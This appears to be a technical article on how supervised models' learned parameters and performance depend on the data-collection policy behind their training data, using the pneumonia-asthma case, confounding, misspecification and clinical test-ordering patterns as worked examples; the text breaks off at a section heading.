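# Stability and Robustness of Learned Models When the Data-Collection Policy Changes

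## What stable and robust mean for a learned model

A supervised learning algorithm fits a model to recorded cases so that the model can predict the outcome of a new case from its features. Many datasets record cases in which someone was acting, such as a doctor treating patients or an expert steering a robot. The rule behind those actions, written down or not, is the *data-collection policy*, which researchers also call the behaviour policy. Hospitals revise their guidelines and engineers replace their controllers, so people often use a model under a different policy from the one that shaped its training data.

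A model is *stable* if its learned parameters, or the predictions they imply, would stay the same when the data-collection policy changes. It is *robust* if its performance on a stated measure would stay nearly the same. Much of the early work on these properties concerned medical risk scores, but the problem also arises in robotics today. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that video models trained on expert demonstrations tend to ignore their action input.

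### The pneumonia study

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project on the cost of medical care. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight statistical and machine-learning methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia as inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each method used up to 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, other illnesses and laboratory values, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers wanted to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home.

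One of the eight methods, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), produced if-then rules that a person could read. On one of the project's datasets, it produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than patients in general. This finding became widely known only later, through *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than average. Logistic regression found the same association, as did the additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the 14,199 patients two decades later. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have sent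 asthmatics home first, depriving them of the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

An ordinary accuracy check could not have caught this. The researchers had set aside 4,352 patients for testing, but these came from the same hospitals and the same months as the 9,847 in the training set. The asthmatics among them had presumably gone to intensive care too, and a model that gave them a low risk was right about them. The additive model reached an AUC of 0.857 with its asthma term in place. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived.)

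The team noticed the asthma rule because they could read it. They then decided against using neural networks on real patients, although these were their most accurate models, because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Caruana and colleagues point out that in a logistic regression, one can simply change the sign of the asthma weight or set it to zero. This corrects the direction of the error, but the right size of the weight is hard to estimate if nearly all asthmatics got intensive care, because the records then hold little information about how they would have fared without it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk in the additive model, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care was the reason there too.

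### Three risks for the same patient

Let $X$ be a patient's features, $A$ the action the doctors took, and $Y$ the outcome, with $Y=1$ if the patient dies. The policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the doctors take action $a$ for a patient with features $x$. The *potential outcome* $Y[a]$ is the outcome the patient would have under action $a$, whether or not the doctors took it. Each patient has one potential outcome for each possible action, but the records contain at most one of them.

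With these symbols one can write down three different risks, all of which a doctor might loosely call "this patient's risk of dying".

The plainest is $P(Y \mid X)$, the risk for patients with these features under whatever care such patients happened to get. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call it the risk "under current care". It is an average over actions, and the policy supplies the weights:

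$$P_\pi(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, P_\pi(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every asthmatic with pneumonia would have a 5% risk of dying in intensive care and a 20% risk on an ordinary ward, while other pneumonia patients have a 10% risk. If doctors send 90% of asthmatics to intensive care, the average risk for asthmatics is 6.5% and asthma looks protective. If they send only 10%, the average is 18.5% and asthma looks dangerous, even though the disease and the care in each setting are the same.

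Adding the treatment to the model as a further predictor gives $P(Y \mid X, A)$, the risk among patients who actually received a given action. This removes the dependence on the policy only if the doctors did not act on something that the records omit. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the primary-care records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. For one illustrative woman who takes medication for blood pressure, the model predicts a risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%, but this does not mean that stopping the medication would lower her risk. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk of disease. Something that influences both the action and the outcome in this way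 is a *confounder*.

To choose a treatment, a doctor needs $P(Y[a] \mid X)$, the risk for a patient with features $X$ if the doctor takes action $a$. Treatments can also run over time, and *Prediction under interventions* (2023) extends the definition to the risk of an event before a stated date under a strategy such as "never start treatment" or "start now and continue". Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish several questions one can ask about risk when treatment begins after the prediction, and argue that a prediction study should define its question as carefully as a causal study does.

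*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) states two assumptions under which $P(Y \mid X, A=a)$ and $P(Y[a] \mid X)$ are equal. The recorded outcome must be the potential outcome for the action the doctors took, and the features must include every confounder. Estimating this distribution from data also requires *overlap*, meaning that doctors sometimes took each relevant action in every kind of case.

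The decision in the pneumonia project required $P(Y[\text{home}] \mid X)$, but the records could only provide $P(Y \mid X)$ among inpatients. Ambrosino and colleagues noted that any model trained on these data had learned to predict inpatient mortality. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. This assumption was false for asthmatics, and Cooper and colleagues saw no ideal way to test it, because randomly sending severely ill patients home would be unethical.

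### The definitions

Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss that training tries to make small. A policy $\pi$ gives rise to a distribution of cases $P_\pi$, and on that distribution the model has an expected loss. Training aims at the parameters that minimise it:

$$L(\theta, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P_\pi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big], \qquad \theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, \pi).$$

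The model is stable over a set of policies $\Pi$ if $\theta^*(\pi)$ is the same for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$. In the invented asthma example, the best prediction for an asthmatic is 6.5% under one policy and 18.5% under the other, so a model of $P(Y \mid X)$ is unstable over those two policies.

A claim that a model is stable has to specify the set $\Pi$. A model that conditions on treatment may be stable when doctors only treat more or fewer patients, but become unstable when they start to base treatment on a symptom they do not record. The definition also refers to expected loss, which we could know exactly only with unlimited data. Two finite samples collected under the same policy will give slightly different parameters because of sampling noise, which does not count as instability.

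Robustness concerns a model's loss or another measure of performance, such as the AUC. One can test it in two ways, depending on which policy one changes.

One can change the policy behind the training data by training a model under each policy and scoring all the models on the same test set. This compares $L(\theta^*(\pi), \pi_0)$ across different $\pi$ with $\pi_0$ fixed. Schulam and Saria did this with simulated hospital patients. They trained the same ordinary model in two *regimes*, datasets that each have one particular policy in force, and tested both versions on the same patients. The AUC was 0.853 after training in regime A and 0.832 after training in regime B.

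Alternatively, one can keep the trained model $\theta$ fixed and compare $L(\theta, \pi)$ under different policies $\pi$ in force at use. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) ask, for instance, how large a diagnostic model's expected loss could become if clinicians ordered blood tests differently while the patient population stayed the same.

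If a hospital retrains a model on its own records and then tests it on its own patients, it changes the data-collection policy for both training and testing, so a drop in the score could come from either change.

Stability guarantees robustness to the training policy, because identical parameters get identical scores on a common test set, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to the policy in effect when the model is used. A model can also be robust in both senses without being stable.

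A model can be stable and robust but still useless. For example, a model that gives every patient a risk of 10% is perfectly stable, and because its AUC is 0.5 under every policy, it is also perfectly robust on that measure. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) explicitly counts a model that performs badly on both training and test data as robust, because its performance is consistent.

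### Robust but unstable

Suppose a ward takes every patient's temperature with two thermometers, and a linear model predicts the length of stay from the two readings. If the thermometers always agree, only the sum of their weights matters. Weights of 0.8 and 0 (in days per degree) give the same predictions as 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.4. The loss therefore has a line of minimisers, and the data don't determine which one the fitting procedure finds.

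A small difference in policy can determine which weights are best. Suppose the staff of one ward recalibrate the first thermometer every morning and neglect the second, which drifts by about a hundredth of a degree. The second reading adds no information to the first, so the best weights are 0.8 and 0. In another ward the staff do the reverse, and the best weights are 0 and 0.8. The parameters have changed as much as they could. If the second ward uses the first ward's model, however, its predictions change by only about 0.008 days, or twelve minutes, so the model is robust to the change of policy even though its parameters are unstable.

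This instability hardly moves the predictions, but predictions can also change without any loss of performance if the performance measure does not depend on what changed. Suppose a treatment halves everyone's risk of death. A model of $P(Y \mid X)$ might learn risks of 10%, 20% and 40% for three groups of patients in a hospital that treats nobody, and 5%, 10% and 20% in a hospital that treats everybody. Both models rank the groups in the same order, so they have the same AUC on any common test set. But the first model's predicted risks are twice the second's, which matters to anyone who reads them as probabilities.

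### Stable but not robust

For the opposite case, take two groups of patients whose true risks of death are 5% and 40%, and a model that has learned exactly these two numbers. A hospital then changes its admission rule so that fewer low-risk patients enter the records. As long as the rule depends only on which group a patient belongs to, the risk within each group stays where it was. The best parameters therefore stay where they were, and the model is stable. For every 1,000 patients the records look like this:

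| Admission rule | Low-risk group | High-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 500 patients, 25 deaths | 500 patients, 200 deaths | 0.75 |
| 90% high-risk | 100 patients, 5 deaths | 900 patients, 360 deaths | 0.57 |

The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly drawn patient who died higher than a randomly drawn patient who survived, with a tie counting half. With equal shares, 89% of the deaths and 39% of the survivors are in the high-risk group, so the patient who died scores strictly higher in 0.89 × 0.61, or about 54%, of draws. In another 41% of draws, the two patients come from the same group and tie, which brings the AUC to 0.75. Under the new rule, 99% of the deaths and 85% of the survivors are in the high-risk group. Most draws are now ties, and the AUC falls to 0.57 even though every predicted probability is still exactly right.

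Like the AUC, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome gets worse, rising from 0.144 to 0.221, because an outcome with a probability of 40% is harder to predict than one with a probability of 5%. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, remains perfect. Whether this model counts as robust therefore depends on the measure, and someone who saw only the AUC might retrain the model even though nothing was wrong with it.

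Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that if $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed while the mix of patients changes, a perfectly calibrated model remains perfectly calibrated, provided the new patients are of kinds that occurred in training. The AUC will usually change. This applies to prognosis, where a model predicts a later outcome from present features. In diagnosis, where a model infers a disease from its symptoms, van Amsterdam expects the reverse, with a steady AUC and shifting calibration. Data from a review of cardiovascular models fit the claims about AUC: when other researchers tested the models on new patients, the variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, the review included only 16 validation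 studies of 11 diagnostic models, out of 1,170 studies in all, and had no figures on calibration.

Stability does keep the error constant in some special settings. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, prove this for linear models with Gaussian noise, using a definition of stability based on causal graphs. In these models, the part of the outcome that the features don't explain has the same spread for every case, so a new mix of cases doesn't change how hard prediction is. For deaths and other yes-or-no outcomes, that spread can vary from case to case, as the two groups above show.

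### Neural networks and the choice of what to compare

As with the two thermometers, different weights in a neural network can produce the same predictions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. If a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, as is common, doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change any prediction either. Two training runs on the same data, from different random starting points, will normally end with quite different weights, so comparing weights across policies would show "instability" everywhere.

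For some simpler models, we can resolve this ambiguity with a convention that picks one representative from each set of equivalent parameters. In an additive model, for example, we can add a constant to one term and subtract it from another without changing any prediction. Caruana and colleagues rule this out by making each term average zero over the training set and using a single separate constant for the baseline risk. This convention still depends on the policy, because an admission rule that changes who is in the training set changes the averages, which shifts every curve up or down.

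For neural networks, it is sensible to compare predictions by giving the same cases to models trained under different policies and measuring how far their outputs differ. Schulam and Saria did this in their simulation, although their models were not neural networks. Between regimes A and B, the ordinary model's risk score for the same patient differed by an average of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also compared the two rankings of patients with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair. It was 0.857, so the rankings ordered about 7% of pairs differently. The AUC fell by only 0.021, so comparing performance alone would have made the two models look more alike than they were.

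Comparing two models' predictions shows only whether they agree on the cases tested. When the two thermometers agree, a model that gives them weights of 0.8 and 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives them weights of 0 and 0.8. If one thermometer breaks, their predictions differ. A claim that a neural network is stable should therefore state which cases the test used, and these should include the kinds of case that a new policy would make common.

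### How authors use the words

The literature does not keep these terms apart. Schulam and Saria apply "unstable" both to risk scores that change and to an AUC that changes. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria use "robustness" and "stability" in their title, and more or less interchangeably, for the performance of a fixed model. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) also uses "stability" for performance under changed data, which is robustness by the definitions above. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) retrains and retests models on altered images, and calls one kind of accuracy "stable" and another "unstable". *Holistic Deep Learning* (2021) calls a network stable if it depends little on the particular split of the data into training and validation sets.

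"Robust" has several senses. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, reports that subfields define it differently, and offers a general definition in which a model is robust if its performance is insensitive to errors in its parameters. Xu (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, calls a learning algorithm robust if its error on a test case stays close to its error on similar training cases. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, prefer "reliability", partly because "robustness" reminds people of robust statistics, an older field with its own methods.

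*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the *target* of a robustness claim, which is supposed to stay the same, from its *modifiers*, which vary. Here the modifier is always the data-collection policy. For stability, the target is the learned parameters or predictions, and for robustness it is performance. When a paper calls a model stable or robust, it helps to identify the target and modifier before comparing its results with those of other papers.

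"Stable" also has two other uses. Algorithmic stability concerns the effect of replacing a single training example. *PRBench* (2025) uses it to bound the gap between a model's training error and its expected error on new data. A training run is called stable when the loss comes down without diverging, which can happen even if the model learns that asthma protects against pneumonia.

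## Why supervised learners absorb the policy behind their data

A supervised learner fits whatever regularities its training cases contain, and some of those come from the people or machines that were acting when the data were collected. Their policy can get into a model in four ways: through averaging over actions, unrecorded reasons for those actions, a model of the wrong form, and decisions about what to measure. Several of these usually occur in the same dataset, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

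### Averaging over actions

The models in the pneumonia study did not receive the treatment as an input, so they learned each group's average risk under the treatments the hospitals gave. The following invented numbers extend that case to a hospital that also sends some patients without asthma to intensive care. Under policy A, doctors send 95% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients there. Under policy B, they send 10% of all patients.

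| | Risk without intensive care | Risk in intensive care | Average risk, policy A | Average risk, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 8% | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| No asthma | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The 8.6% for asthmatics under policy A is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 20%, and the other averages are calculated the same way. A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature would give asthma a weight of −0.11 under policy A and +0.79 under policy B.

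With a single treatment, it is easy to work out how far a change of policy will move the prediction. Let $p(x)$ be the share of patients with features $x$ who get the treatment, and let $r_0(x)$ and $r_1(x)$ be their risks without it and with it. The average risk is

$$P_\pi(Y=1 \mid X=x) = r_0(x) - p(x)\,[\,r_0(x) - r_1(x)\,],$$

so the prediction moves by the change in the treated share times the benefit of the treatment. Between policies A and B the treated share of asthmatics falls by 85 percentage points. Intensive care lowers their risk by 12 points, so their average risk rises by 10.2 points. If doctors keep sending 10% of the other patients to intensive care, asthma looks protective whenever they send more than 87.5% of asthmatics there.

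A treatment that doesn't work doesn't change these averages, no matter how doctors assign it. The distortion is largest for patients who benefit most from a treatment and nearly always get it. These patients would also be harmed most if a doctor withheld the treatment because the prediction was low. More records don't reduce the distortion, because data from a million patients under policy A would only give a more precise estimate of the 8.6%.

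Schulam and Saria's hospital simulation isolates this cause. In it, a treatment raised a marker of the patient's health for two hours, and the models predicted at hour 12 the marker's value at hour 24. The ordinary model averaged over whatever treatments were given in between. Schulam and Saria compared it with a second model of identical form whose training objective accounted for each treatment explicitly. The ordinary model's risk scores shifted noticeably between regimes A and B, but the second model's changed by only 0.001 on average. Since the two models differed only in their training objective, the averaging must have caused almost all of the ordinary model's instability.

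### Reasons that nobody recorded

Giving the model the treatment as an input stops this averaging, but the predictions can still depend on the policy if the records omit a confounder, as in the blood-pressure example.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. The doctors can see which patients these are, but nobody records it. Without treatment, 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases die, and treatment halves both risks. The doctors treat 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones. Out of 100 patients, they treat 5 mild and 45 severe cases. On average, 0.25 of the mild cases and 9 of the severe cases die, which is 18.5% of the treated patients. Of the 45 mild and 5 severe cases left untreated, 4.5 and 2 die on average, or 13% of the untreated patients. A second hospital might do the reverse, perhaps because it reserves a scarce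 treatment for patients with good prospects, and a third might choose at random.

| Who gets the treatment | Deaths among the treated | Deaths among the untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of mild cases, 90% of severe cases | 18.5% | 13% |
| 90% of mild cases, 10% of severe cases | 6.5% | 37% |
| Half of each | 12.5% | 25% |

Only the data collected under the random policy show the true effect. A model trained at the first hospital would learn that the treatment increases deaths, and one trained at the second would learn that it prevents more than four fifths of them. All three hospitals treat exactly half of their patients, so comparing treatment rates would not reveal a change of policy.

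The model is still averaging, but now over the unrecorded severity. If $u$ stands for whatever the records omit, then

$$P_\pi(Y=1 \mid x, a) = \sum_u P_\pi(u \mid x, a)\, P(Y[a]=1 \mid x, u).$$

The last factor describes the patients and the treatment, and it is the same in all three hospitals. The weights $P_\pi(u \mid x, a)$ depend on which patients the doctors chose to treat. At the first hospital 90% of treated patients are severe cases, and at the second 10% are. If the staff recorded severity, a model could learn the four risks separately (5% and 10% for mild cases, 20% and 40% for severe ones), which are the same in every hospital.

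The same thing can happen in diagnosis, where the treatment came before the prediction. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, describe an example in which a hospital screens for meningitis, and smoking both raises the risk of meningitis and causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. If the records omit smoking, a beta-blocker prescription becomes a sign that the patient may smoke, and so a sign of meningitis. The strength of that sign depends on how readily doctors prescribe the drug to smokers, which varies between doctors and hospitals.

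Schulam and Saria's simulation also included a regime C, whose treatment policy violated the assumptions of their second model. That model had been almost perfectly stable between regimes A and B, but the risk scores it produced after training in regime C differed from those of regime A by 0.128 on average, and its AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.829. Its rankings were less stable than the ordinary model's, with a Kendall's $\tau$ between regimes A and C of 0.562, against 0.640. Accounting for treatment therefore may not give even partial protection when the assumptions fail.

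### A model of the wrong form

A model can depend on the policy even if the records are complete and the outcome is deterministic. Suppose a vehicle's braking distance $y$ is exactly the square of its speed $x$, in invented units, and an engineer fits a straight line to recorded stops. A cautious driver's speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bold driver's between 1 and 2.

The best line is $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$ for the cautious driver's data and $y = 3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$ for the bold driver's. Each line has a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006, on the data it came from, so both appear to fit well. On the bold driver's speeds, however, the cautious driver's line has a mean squared error of about 1.34, which is 241 times as large. At a speed of 2, it predicts a braking distance of 1.83, but the true distance is 4.

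Pooling the two datasets doesn't solve the problem. With equal amounts of data from both drivers, the best line has a slope of 2 and a mean squared error of about 0.09, and a different mixture would give a different line. A model with a squared term would learn $y = x^2$ from either driver's data.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, state the general result that the best coefficients in least-squares regression depend on the distribution of the inputs unless the true average outcome is a linear function of those inputs. Two studies can therefore use the same variables and the same model, make no mistakes, and still get different coefficients because they sampled different regions of the input space. Analysts who combine such studies may attribute the disagreement to real differences between the populations. Buja and colleagues also point out that a wrong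 model can look right when the range of inputs is narrow, since almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. A policy that keeps its inputs within a narrow range thus hides the model error that will matter when the policy changes.

In a later paper, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, turn this result into a definition that covers most kinds of regression. Write $P_{Y\mid X}$ for the relationship between inputs and outcome, $P_X$ for the distribution of inputs, and $\theta(P_{Y\mid X} \otimes P_X)$ for the best parameters when the data combine the two. The parameters are *well-specified* if

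$$\theta(P_{Y\mid X} \otimes P_X) = \theta(P_{Y\mid X} \otimes P'_X)$$

for every pair of input distributions on which they can be computed at all. In other words, in a well-specified model the parameters do not depend on where the inputs happened to fall.

The loss over a dataset is an average of the losses at individual inputs, weighted by the input distribution, and a change of policy changes those weights. If one parameter setting, $\theta_0$, gives the lowest possible expected loss at every input, it is best under any weights. But if the model's form is wrong, no single setting is best at every input, and the weights determine which inputs the model fits well and which it fits poorly.

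Whether a model is well-specified depends on which parameters and which relationship are in question, so a model can be right in the respects that matter and wrong in others. For example, the slopes of a linear regression are well-specified as long as the average outcome is linear in the inputs, even if the noise is larger for some inputs than for others. Buja and colleagues warn that models of real data are always misspecified to some degree. They illustrate this with a linear model of the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. A higher minority share went with fewer homeless people when they gave more weight to tracts with a small minority share, but with more homeless people when they gave more weight to tracts with a large one.

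Misspecification can also make a model depend on the policy even when the treatment is an input. In the invented asthma table, intensive care helps asthmatics by 12 points and other patients by 5. A linear model with one weight for asthma and one for intensive care cannot represent this difference. If half of the patients have asthma, a least-squares fit puts the benefit of intensive care at 7.4 points under policy A and 8.5 under policy B, and the weight for asthma at 5.4 points under policy A and 9.3 under policy B. Both signs are now right, which is a great improvement on the model that ignored treatment, but the sizes still depend on the policy. Adding a term for the combination of asthma and intensive care would remove the dependence.

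### The policy for measuring

Ordering a blood test is also an action. It usually has no direct effect on the patient's disease, but it affects the model through the features. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so the presence, absence and timing of a result all carry information about what they were thinking.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and doctors order a test for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Then 47% of tested patients have the disease, against 2.4% of untested ones, so a model can use the test order to predict disease before any result comes back. If the hospital then starts testing 80% of all patients at random, the order is no longer related to the disease, and the true risk is 10% with or without it. The old model still assigns a 47% risk to everyone with an order, so it predicts an overall disease rate of 38% when the true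 rate is 10%.

In an example of this kind, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, note that a model that ignored everything about the test, including its result, would perform equally well under every testing policy. But it would lose the result, which is usually the most useful thing in the record, and they consider this too cautious when testing policies change only moderately.

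*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) shows how much real models could gain from traces of the data-collection policy. The study used the records of all 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year (2005 to 2006) to predict whether each would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, the mere presence of an order was significantly associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Orders usually went with lower survival, but for 22 tests, such as those typical of routine checkups, they went with higher survival. The study also compared the predictive accuracy of a test's result with that of its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 tests.

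The white blood cell count shows why. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival was also low, at 78.9%, among patients whose normal count came less than a day after their previous test, because doctors rarely repeat the test so soon unless they are worried. A model trained on such records would learn something true about the patients, but it would do so through the working habits of two hospitals, which can change even when the patients stay the same.

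Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, logged every prediction for 212 patients by BEACON, a system that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. The predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22 hours, even for patients who deteriorated within the following eight hours. The model was partly using recent test orders as a proxy for the doctors' concern. If the unit decided to draw blood less often, its patients' risk scores would drop even though the patients were no healthier. Staff at the bedside could not see this fault because they would see no alarm whether the model had missed a deterioration or the patient needed no alarm.

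The problem is harder to judge if the outcome is itself a decision. In one experiment in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), a model predicted whether patients would be admitted to hospital, using laboratory data available after three hours. Clinicians may order tests because they already expect to admit the patient. The model may then have learned their intentions from the orders, and part of the new data's apparent value would come from those intentions.

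The best recent evidence on whether such patterns carry over to other hospitals comes from Pike (2026), *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. Pike used data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. One set of features summarised how each patient's measurements changed over time. A larger set added observation patterns, meaning how often and when staff took the measurements. Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients at one institution and scored them by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Lower scores are better.

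Observation patterns reduced the log loss by 0.0056 for 21,682 later patients at the same institution. They made no clear difference for 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, where the loss rose by 0.0011 (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to 0.0036). When each hospital counted equally, the patterns made predictions somewhat worse. The summaries of how the measurements changed over time, by contrast, improved on a patient's latest values by about the same amount in both settings.

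Observation patterns can still be useful outside the hospital that produced them. When Pike trained the models on the multi-hospital data instead, the patterns helped in hospitals left out of the training set and at the original institution. They still helped there after Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that a varied training set lets a model learn what many measurement policies have in common instead of the specifics of one. The hospitals also differed in their patients and how they defined some variables, so the comparison can't show that variety alone made the difference.

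Pike also simulated a change in measurement policy by deleting measurements at random. In models trained on the multi-hospital data, observation patterns had improved predictions, but they made predictions worse when 75% of the measurements were missing. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the benefit, but the retrained model did worse on complete records. The patterns were therefore still informative, but the deletion had changed what a given pattern meant. Random deletion only crudely imitates a real policy, because staff who measure less would still concentrate on the patients who worry them.

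Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, argue that a model should not ignore the observation process. A clinical presence shift is a change in how patients' interactions with the health system produce records. For example, hospitals order tests differently at weekends. The researchers trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends. A network that learned to predict the timing and choice of the next tests alongside the patient's survival transferred better to the weekend patients than models that ignored the observation process.

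The two studies are compatible. The weekend and weekday patients came from the same institution, and Pike also found that observation patterns kept their value within one institution. A hospital's staff probably judge a patient's condition in much the same way on Saturday as on Friday, even if they order fewer tests, but staff at another hospital may follow different rules.

### When the dependence vanishes

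A model's parameters no longer depend on the data-collection policy if five conditions hold together:

- The model receives the action as an input.
- The records contain every reason for acting that also bears on the outcome.
- The model's form can match the true relationship.
- The policy sometimes takes every relevant action in every kind of case.
- There is ample data.

The first two conditions make $P(Y[a] \mid X)$ the model's target, which does not involve the policy. The policy still affects how often each combination of features and action appears in the data. But if the model's form is right, the same parameters are best whatever those frequencies are, by the argument for well-specified models. The last two conditions ensure that the data can identify these parameters.

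The records must include the reasons for measuring as well as for treating. If doctors order a test only because of recorded symptoms, the order adds nothing to what those symptoms already show about the disease, and a change in the testing policy does no harm. Schulam and Saria make the separate assumption for their model that, given the patient's history, the timing of a measurement carries no information about its value. Reasons that have no bearing on the outcome can stay unrecorded. If two doctors with similar patients prefer different treatments, that even helps, because similar patients then get different treatments.

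*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the actions vary too little, a false rule can fit the data almost as well as the true one. In its simulation, a ball's next height is its current height $y$ plus the action $a$, with some noise. The policy pushes the ball towards a height of 62.5 with an action close to $(62.5 - y)/15$. In the recorded data, $y$ is therefore always close to $62.5 - 15a$, so the false rule $62.5 - 14a$ fits almost as well as the true rule $y + a$. At a height of 32.5, the policy's action is about 2, and both rules predict 34.5. With an action of 3 at the same height, the true rule predicts 35.5 and the false one predicts 20.5.

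A supervised model that received both the height and the action learned the false rule that larger actions lower the ball. The records omitted nothing and the policy was slightly random, so unlimited data would have revealed the error. With a finite dataset, the model could distinguish the false rule from the true one only through the small random part of the action. A learner needs more data when actions vary less, and experts' actions often vary very little.

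When data are limited, the training method itself can also make a model depend on the data-collection policy. Many methods add a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, to keep the model from fitting noise. Buja and colleagues show that in ridge regression, a common method of this kind, the fitted slopes generally depend on the input distribution even if the true relationship is linear. Suppose, for illustration, that the true slope is 2 and the penalty is 1. The fitted slope is 1 if the input has a variance of 1, but 1.8 if a bolder policy raises the variance to 9. A policy that hardly varies a dose will therefore make the dose look less important than it is. Analysts usually let the penalty shrink as the dataset grows, so this effect fades with ample data.

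Flexible models such as large neural networks meet the condition on form more easily, but only where there are data. A network trained on the cautious driver's speeds could match the curve closely between 0 and 1, but its training would not determine its prediction at 2.

Schulam and Saria stress that the data cannot confirm the assumptions behind a counterfactual model. For example, the hospital that treats mostly severe cases has death rates of 18.5% among the treated and 13% among the untreated. A hospital that gave a harmful treatment at random could have exactly the same records, so telling the two apart requires knowing how the doctors chose whom to treat.

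### Training only on untreated cases

A model meant to predict risk without treatment still depends on the policy when it is trained only on untreated patients. Schulam and Saria point out that the policy also chose who was left untreated, and that these patients differ from the ones for whom the model will have to make predictions.

Deleting treated patients removes the averaging over actions. In the invented asthma table, it gives the correct untreated risks under both policies, 20% with asthma and 10% without. But under policy A only 5% of asthmatics remain. Of 1,000 asthmatics, deletion would leave 50, with about 10 deaths and a 95% confidence interval for their risk of roughly 9% to 31%. If the model's form is also wrong, it will mainly fit the patients without asthma, who now make up most of the data.

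Unrecorded reasons for treatment bias the model just as much as before. In the severity example, the true risk without treatment is 25% across all patients. A model trained only on untreated patients would learn 13% at the hospital that treats mostly severe cases and 37% at the one that treats mostly mild cases. The 13% estimate is dangerously low because deleting the treated patients removed those who would have done worst without treatment.

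Deleting treated patients can introduce a new error if treatment may begin some time after the prediction, because whether a patient counts as untreated then depends on what happens later. A patient who dies within the first hour may never be treated and so stays in the dataset, as does one who recovers so quickly that nobody considers treatment. A patient who slowly gets worse is likely to be treated and therefore removed. The remaining cases contain too many early deaths and quick recoveries, in proportions that depend on how long doctors usually wait before treating.

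## Deciding whether a model needs stability, robustness or neither

A model that does not depend on its data-collection policy is hard to obtain, and for some purposes it would be the wrong model. Whether someone needs one depends on what they will use it for and how far the policy may differ from the one that produced the training data.

### Four questions about one patient

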